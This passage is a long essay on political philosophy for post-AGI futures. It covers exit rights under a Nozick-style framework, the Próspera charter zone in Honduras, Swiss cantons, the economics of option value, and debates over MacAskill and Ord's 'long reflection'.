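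*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* argues that the problem probably isn't fatal, since liberals have always relied on a state to protect people's freedom. States have often abused that role, so people who can't leave the framework need to restrain it through voice. They would need elections for the people who run it, courts that can overrule those people, and a short list of its powers. A world built around exit would therefore still need a democratic framework, even if some of its communities were monarchies.

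The list of powers may not stay short. Alexander's wizard begins by banning war and ends up with schools and a tax system, and each addition is reasonable. Using the powers also requires judgement. UniGov punishes anyone who uses the slightest coercion to keep a member from leaving, so it has to decide whether a mother's threat never to speak to her daughter again counts as coercion. Alexander, half joking, has UniGov burn the offending city to the ground. A real enforcer would have to punish a father who hid a passport to stop someone leaving, without hurting neighbours who might want to leave too.

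### Children and captives

Nozick saw that children were a difficulty for his framework, because they must somehow learn about the alternatives and their parents might badly want them not to. Alexander's visiting teacher is the most practical answer in this literature, and it resembles what reformers have wanted for children in enclosed religious schools. But the teacher works for UniGov, and the list of communities she reads out always starts with UniGov's own capital, as the neutral choice. Parents could reasonably call that recruitment. The class would be fairer if current and former members of each community described it.

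Someone must also decide when a child may leave. A seven-year-old who asks to leave after an argument about bedtime shouldn't be allowed to, but a fifteen-year-old whose parents have arranged her marriage probably should.

Adults who are locked up can't reach an embassy, so the people who run the framework have to find them. This revives the dispute between Okin and Kukathas over when outsiders should intervene. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* expects that question to be even harder to judge when the people intervening are vastly more powerful than the community. One way to limit the intrusion would be to check only whether people can leave. An inspector could speak to every adult alone once a year and ask whether she wanted to go, without asking how the community prays or who does the cooking. Some frightened people would still say they were happy, but the visits would make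 it difficult for a community to hide somebody.

### Dangerous neighbours

The right to leave does not protect people from harm by a community they never joined. Alexander's example is carbon, which builds up slowly and is easy to measure. A settlement of a few hundred people who could make a deadly virus would be far more dangerous, and if the virus spread everywhere, nobody could escape by moving. The framework would need inspectors to check such communities before they did anything wrong. As smaller groups become able to do great damage, the inspectors will have to look into more people's affairs.

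Defenders can point out that inspectors needn't supervise a whole way of life. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material in most of the world's countries and has no say over their schools or marriages. A framework could track a few dangerous materials and machines in the same way. But North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. To prevent that, the framework would need the power to enter a community by force, which would make it stronger than anything Nozick had in mind.

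### When everyone drifts the same way

Communities can also disappear without anyone attacking them. Suppose two communities start with 10,000 people each. One grows by 3 per cent a year because it has large families and attracts newcomers, and the other grows by 1 per cent. After a century the first has about 192,000 people and the second about 27,000. After two centuries the second makes up only 2 per cent of their combined population. It is larger than it has ever been, but most employers, film-makers and software companies cater to the other community, and its young people have more and more reasons to move.

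*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* explains that liberal pluralists object to domination and don't value diversity for its own sake. They would therefore accept everyone freely choosing the same life, but not competition that leaves people with no real alternative. These cases are hard to tell apart. When the last family in a farming valley sells up, it is usually partly because the children preferred the city and partly because the school closed when other families left.

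Alexander would let communities limit their contact with outsiders to protect themselves. Taken literally, this would let the elders of a strict community keep members from learning that other ways of life exist, except through what UniGov's teacher told them in class. Hope and Ludlow's rule usefully corrects this by letting a community refuse broadcasts and advertising but not stop a member from visiting the outside world or writing to people there. The community could also hold its land in common, so that one family's decision to sell didn't force out the rest, though neither rule would preserve a way of life that its members no longer wanted.

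### Somewhere to go

The wizard solves the last problem by magic, with an archipelago that has empty islands for anyone who asks. On Earth, nearly all the habitable land already belongs to a state, so a new community has to persuade a government to host it. To give people who leave somewhere to go, Hope and Ludlow suggest requiring communities organised around work and trade to be open to everyone, while letting those organised around a culture restrict entry. They don't settle who would pay to get a newcomer started.

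Technology might make room for social experiments by opening up the sea or other planets. But a settlement on Mars would be a bad place to test exit rights, because people would need a spaceship to leave and whoever controlled the air could dictate terms. Online communities need no land, but their members are still subject to the police and taxes of the country they live in. For the foreseeable future, most experiments will need a country willing to host them.

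Honduras has shown how unreliable a host country can be. In 2009 the economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities, in which a developing country would place a thinly populated area under different institutions to encourage growth. PeaceLink, an Italian activist site hostile to the idea, recounts in *Torna l’offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese* how Honduras adopted it. The Supreme Court struck down the first version in October 2012. Congress removed four of the judges that December and a month later passed a constitutional amendment allowing similar zones, known as ZEDEs.

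The best-known zone is Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán. According to *Próspera*, an article in the Uruguayan newspaper la diaria, a company registered in Delaware created the zone in 2017 with about $120 million, some of it from the Silicon Valley investors Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman. The zone had its own taxes, regulations and courts. Residents join by signing a contract, and those who give it up can move a few miles away to the rest of Honduras. A second la diaria article cites the company's claim of more than 500 businesses and 1,700 residents from 40 countries. Próspera also offers electronic residency to people abroad, so many of these residents may not live there.

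People in the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock had not chosen this. PeaceLink reports that they protested in 2020 because nobody had properly consulted them. Xiomara Castro then won the presidency after promising to abolish the zones. Congress repealed the law that allowed them, and investors began an arbitration claim against Honduras for about $10 billion. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start.

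Castro's government had also withdrawn Honduras from the World Bank body that hears such claims, but La Prensa's *Conciliación, una opción para Honduras ante las demandas millonarias en el Ciadi* (2026) reports that pending cases went ahead. Her successor, Nasry Asfura, took office in January 2026. *One month in, can Honduras’ new president put the country* (Bozmoski and Palacios, 2026) describes his platform as jobs and legal certainty for business. In March he signed the convention to rejoin the body.

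Even a friendlier president hasn't settled the zone's status. On 15 September 2026 Próspera swore in its own "civil prosecutor", whose duties included collecting unpaid taxes and keeping public order. The attorney general disputed the appointment but at first considered talks, according to *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE* (Lopez, 2026). On 21 September his office filed a criminal complaint against two people linked to the zone, alleging treason and usurpation of public functions, according to *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (El Heraldo, 2026).

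The company, which isn't a party to the complaint, proposed talks the next day. It said the project had supported 3,500 jobs at its peak and promised to attract more than $1 billion if it could reach an agreement with the government. It wanted the talks to begin by establishing which rules currently apply to its investment. People who moved to Próspera for its rules presumably also want to know which rules apply to them.

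This is good evidence that a community that depends on one government's permission may not outlast that government, especially if many citizens never accepted the arrangement. A zone that local people had voted for might have fared better. Próspera is much weaker evidence about whether the ability to leave makes a community treat its members well. It was a single zone with few rivals, it ran normally for only a few years, and many of its residents were foreigners who could go home and didn't depend on it the way an Amish farmer depends on his district.

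Switzerland has tested a much milder framework for longer. Its 26 cantons set many of their own taxes and run their own schools, and the federal constitution lets Swiss citizens settle in any of them. A town can even change cantons, as Moutier did on 1 January 2026, when it moved from Bern to Jura after a 2021 vote. Nobody can leave the federal level without emigrating, but voters can force a referendum on a federal law by collecting 50,000 signatures.

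In April 1990, the men of the Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden again refused, by show of hands, to let women vote on the canton's affairs. A woman who objected could have moved to a neighbouring canton, an hour away, where women could vote. That November, the Federal Supreme Court ruled that Appenzell Innerrhoden must let women vote, so she didn't have to move to gain that right.

The cantons are also far more alike than Alexander's islands. None of them could set up a theocracy or keep girls out of school. Their similarity makes the framework easier to run, but someone who wants a very different life has little reason to move from one canton to another.

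## Should humanity keep its options open until it knows more?

Several philosophers think that, until humanity knows more, it should put off decisions that nobody could undo or escape. Releasing an organism that spread everywhere would be such a decision, as would giving machines permanent control of every army. By contrast, a Swiss town that regrets changing cantons can vote again, and a family that dislikes its new canton can move back. The philosophers' reasoning resembles a theory that economists developed for deciding whether to build on wild land.

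### Why waiting can be worth paying for

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that someone could develop now, later or never. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners usually dealt with uncertainty by replacing each unknown benefit with its average. Henry showed that this leads them to take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk. If planners leave an ancient forest standing, they can still fell it next year, when they may know more about its value, but they can't restore it after felling it.

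Suppose humanity is considering an irreversible change that is equally likely to be worth 100 or −60. Rejecting it is worth 0. Waiting loses 10 and may reveal which value the change would have.

1. Committing now is worth half of 100 plus half of −60, which is 50 − 30 = 20. That is better than rejecting the change for good.
2. Suppose people are certain to learn the answer by waiting. If the change is good, they go ahead and get 100. If it is bad, they refuse and get 0. The average is 50, and after paying for the wait they have 40.
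3. Now suppose they have only a chance q of learning. If they learn nothing, they are back where they started and will commit, which is worth 20. Waiting is therefore worth 50q + 20(1 − q) − 10, or 10 + 30q.
4. Waiting beats committing now if 10 + 30q is more than 20, so q must be above one third.

The knowledge is worth 30 here, because people who have it can expect 50 instead of 20. If X is the value of the change, we can write this as

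option value = E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0)

where E means the average over what might happen. The first term is the average result if people choose after learning X, and the second is the best they can do by choosing beforehand. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the difference is never negative. But it is zero if waiting teaches people nothing, and it can be smaller than the cost of the wait.

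Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the 1974 argument also assumed knowledge would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. A botanist can study a forest while it stands, but people may not find out what cars will do to a town until they start driving. If people can learn only by acting, q is zero while they wait, and they will learn more from a small trial they can stop than from a pause.

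Option value may also matter less in practice than the theory suggests. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on weighing environmental costs and benefits, describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica. Uncertainty justified protecting more of the forest, but it made much less difference than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. The chapter also notes that waiting can have irreversible effects. A government that delays cutting carbon emissions avoids spending money it can't get back, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime.

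### A pause for all of humanity

Planners deciding about a forest may not know what it contains or what future people will care about. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) extends option value to the second kind of uncertainty. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks humanity faces the same uncertainty. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, quotes an interview in which MacAskill discusses Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but defended slavery. MacAskill expects later generations to find equally bad mistakes in our beliefs. If the Greeks of Aristotle's day had been able to fix their values permanently, Athens might still have slavery.

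MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have therefore proposed a "long reflection". In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that humanity has been able to destroy itself since 1945 and must first make that danger very small, then take its time to work out what it wants, and only afterwards try to fulfil its potential. Until then it would put off irreversible steps such as settling other stars. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects estimates of how long this might take, ranging from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill once imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which he considered very little compared with the billions of years humanity might last.

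In passages from his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) quoted in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, he hopes for a livelier world of many different cultures, with fairly free migration between them. He argues that if people leave one society for another, that is some evidence that the second is better for them. The right to leave would then help humanity learn, as well as protect the people who use it.

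In a 2026 essay for the research group Forethought, MacAskill proposed a broader goal, which he calls viatopia. A viatopia is an intermediate state of society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a good education, which helps a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do. The long reflection is one form it could take. He rejects utopias because every generation's idea of a perfect society has looked terrible to later ones. He also rejects Kevin Kelly's preference for solving problems one at a time. He expects superintelligent AI to bring many huge problems at once, so people will need some way to decide which matter most.

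Optionality is only one of MacAskill's conditions. The others include material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, and debates that better arguments tend to win. He needs these because open options don't guarantee a good choice. *Beyond Existential Risk*, also from Forethought, rejects the assumption that a society that survives will very likely end up close to the best possible one. MacAskill doesn't claim to know what the best one is. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he asked how people should live alongside trillions of AI beings and said, "I have no clue what that good society looks like."

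How urgent it is to keep options open depends on whether society will become harder to change. MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may soon set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* calls the idea that societies start out flexible and later become rigid contentious. If values stay changeable, humanity can correct its mistakes as it goes and has less reason to pause.

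Liberal pluralists, who are permanently committed to the freedom to leave, could disagree with MacAskill if the reflection succeeded. Suppose that after five centuries everyone who had studied the question agreed on the best way to live. There would be nothing left to learn, so options would have no option value, and advocates of viatopia could consistently let the alternatives disappear. Pluralists would still insist that a woman who disliked the best way of life be free to leave it, because they object to anyone having the power to keep her there.

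### What waiting would cost

About 60 million people die each year. If a new technology could prevent one death in ten, delaying it by a decade would lead to roughly 60 million more deaths. But Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if future people count as much as present ones, cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

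That won't persuade someone whose child is ill now. Stocker quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether people alive today should be caryatids, holding up a floor for others to dance on. A reflection lasting 10,000 years would put about 500 generations in that position. Its defenders can answer that they want to postpone only irreversible decisions, and a malaria vaccine isn't one. This answer works less well for a technology that could bring both urgent benefits and irreversible changes, such as an AI system that could design vaccines but could also take over most of the work of government.

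Those who wait may also lose their influence to those who don't. Stocker argues that if the first group to settle the galaxy would gain enormously, a group could rationally break the pause out of self-interest. Once everyone expects somebody to break it, each group has a reason to go first. He compares this to the Allies, who had reason to build the atomic bomb before the Axis powers did, despite the danger to humanity.

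In the worked example, suppose a rival who goes ahead early takes the same gamble that everyone would have taken without further knowledge. The result is worth 20 on average, minus the 10 already lost by waiting, the same as if everyone had waited and learned nothing. Waiting is therefore better than committing now only if the chance that the pause both holds and brings the answer is more than one in three. If each has an independent chance of 55 per cent, the chance of both is only about 30 per cent, so committing now is better.

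Stocker considers whether enormous computers could finish a reflection in days rather than thousands of years, which would leave rivals little time to cheat. But people would have to build the computers first, and he thinks they could make the same irreversible mistakes while doing so.

### Staying safe in the meantime

Ord's plan is for humanity to make itself safe first and then reflect, but Stocker doubts that it can do them in that order. Removing the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and either could be permanent. MacAskill also hoped that people might improve their own intelligence before they reflected, but whether to do that is the kind of question the reflection is meant to settle.

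Dai (2026) raises a related worry in *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He thinks time to think isn't enough, because humans are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, care a great deal about status and are easy to manipulate. Even after dealing with every outside danger, they might stop reflecting too early out of overconfidence. He would rather preserve the conditions in which people have slowly made moral progress, and give nobody the power to derail it for good. Ord replied that he sees the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He pictures the long reflection continuing the messy way philosophy, politics and religion have already improved people's morals, and he is wary of formalising it in case humanity gets stuck.

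This plan is much more modest than a debate among ten billion people, and it may not need a world government. Countries have sometimes agreed to leave a particular question open. In 1959 twelve of them signed the Antarctic Treaty, which set aside rival territorial claims. A later agreement bans mining there, and from 2048 any of the treaty's voting members can ask for a conference to review it. The arrangement has lasted more than sixty years, but hardly anyone yet wants to mine under two kilometres of ice, so governments have given up little by keeping to it.

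The economist Robin Hanson doubts that agreements of this kind could amount to a long reflection. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) argues that many irreversible changes begin as small local choices that people make in similar ways. Within a few decades, the combined result can be impractical to reverse, as when towns came to depend on cars. Preventing all such change for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war. Hanson also fears that people would grow used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could block it for ever.

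Just making a pause easier to end wouldn't avoid this danger, because a temporary majority could then end the pause too soon. *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk* argues that a good reflective process, once set up, probably won't last unless it is locked in. One compromise would be a pause that expires every thirty years unless people renew it. Each generation could then refuse to renew it, although the first to refuse would decide for all the others.

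A static world might also be a bad place to think. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that war and commerce force people to test their beliefs, because false beliefs lose wars and bankrupt firms. Without growth, people might put their effort into taking wealth from one another, and use moral arguments as weapons. It gives the example of Japan under the shoguns, which shut out the world and, it argues, made no great advance as a result. The argument applies most strongly to a pause that also stopped economic growth, and MacAskill doesn't clearly propose one. But it gives a reason to expect q to be lower than philosophers might hope.

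### Who chooses afterwards

Options also do no good if the people who later hold them are cruel or foolish. Writers who prioritize preventing suffering on a vast scale raise this objection. Stocker gives the example of a slave-owning oligarchy that rules a galaxy and could free its slaves at any time, but wouldn't want to. The worst futures are therefore the ones in which the people who hold an option to stop are least likely to use it.

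Suppose people are certain to learn whether the change is good, but there is only a chance r that those in charge will then act well. If those in charge act badly, they either refuse a good change, which is worth 0, or go ahead with a bad one, which is worth −60. These are equally likely, so the average is −30. Waiting is therefore worth 50r − 30(1 − r) − 10, or 80r − 40. This is more than the 20 from committing now only if r is above three quarters.

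Suppose that the bad outcome involves terrible suffering and is worth −600. Committing now would be worth −250, so the sensible alternative to waiting is to rule the change out permanently, which is worth 0. Keeping the option open is worth 350r − 310, which is positive only if r is above about 89 per cent. Someone who thinks the worst outcomes are that bad and doesn't trust future rulers that much should want to close the option now, even though this gives up any chance of the outcome worth 100.

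Closing an option is hard to defend because the people closing it would be no wiser than anyone else. Aristotle's contemporaries, for example, might have ruled out the abolition of slavery. Closing an option is easier to defend if people who disagree about almost everything else agree that using it would be a disaster.

The clearest case for removing an option is the power to make a virus that could kill most of humanity. If 50 groups could each make the virus, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of using it in any year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 40 per cent. Taking this option away from all 50 would keep far more futures open than it would close. In Kreps's theory an extra option can't hurt, but that is because one person makes the choice and can ignore any option she doesn't want.

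Closing such options can be hard. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the last stocks of the smallpox virus. Members of the World Health Organization have argued since the 1990s about whether to destroy these stocks. Researchers might need the virus to test drugs and vaccines, but an escape could be catastrophic. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had made a related virus, horsepox, from DNA they had ordered by post. People might therefore still be able to make the smallpox virus even if the stocks were destroyed.

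### When one group's exit settles everyone's future

A ban on making viruses takes a dangerous power away from people who might harm others, but the conflict between collective and personal options is sharper when people only want to leave. Suppose 5,000 people have built a ship and want to leave for another star before humanity has decided whether anyone should. They threaten nobody and don't ask anyone to take them in, so they seem to have as good a claim to leave as any emigrant could. But nobody could call them back. If their numbers doubled every century, there would be more than ten billion of them after 2,100 years. If humanity took 10,000 years to decide whether to settle the stars, the emigrants' descendants would have settled them long before it decided.

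To keep that question open, some authority would have to stop the ship. It would be preventing people from leaving, which Alexander's UniGov punishes. The passengers might believe that God had commanded them to go, and they would see the authority as locking them in, even if its purpose was to keep humanity from being locked in. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) objects that MacAskill gives little weight to individual conscience, and the passengers would have good reason to agree.

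Letting everyone go their own way could also determine humanity's future without anyone having chosen it. If many groups were free to leave, those that most wanted to expand would probably take most of the territory, whatever else they believed. Parents who could choose their children's genes might each make a reasonable choice, yet after ten generations there might be too few unmodified people to sustain a separate community. A right to refuse modification would protect the couples who used it, but their descendants might have no other unmodified people to marry.

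The conflict appears in MacAskill's plans for migration. He wants people to move fairly freely but also wants to keep any one culture from conquering the rest, and he suggests that this might require international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* objects that the most popular countries might then have to turn people away, so migration would no longer show where people prefer to live. People might also rush to get in before a country reached its limit.

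A ban on leaving for other stars over the next hundred years would take almost nothing from anyone alive, because nobody can make the journey, whereas a limit on moving between countries could trap millions of people under governments they have urgent reasons to escape. Collective waiting is therefore easiest to justify when it forbids one irreversible act, before anyone's life depends on that act, and leaves people otherwise free to live as they like. The 5,000 could still found a settlement on an asteroid and run it by their own rules. But if the authority renewed its ban every century, their descendants would live under a power that nobody had ever been able to leave.
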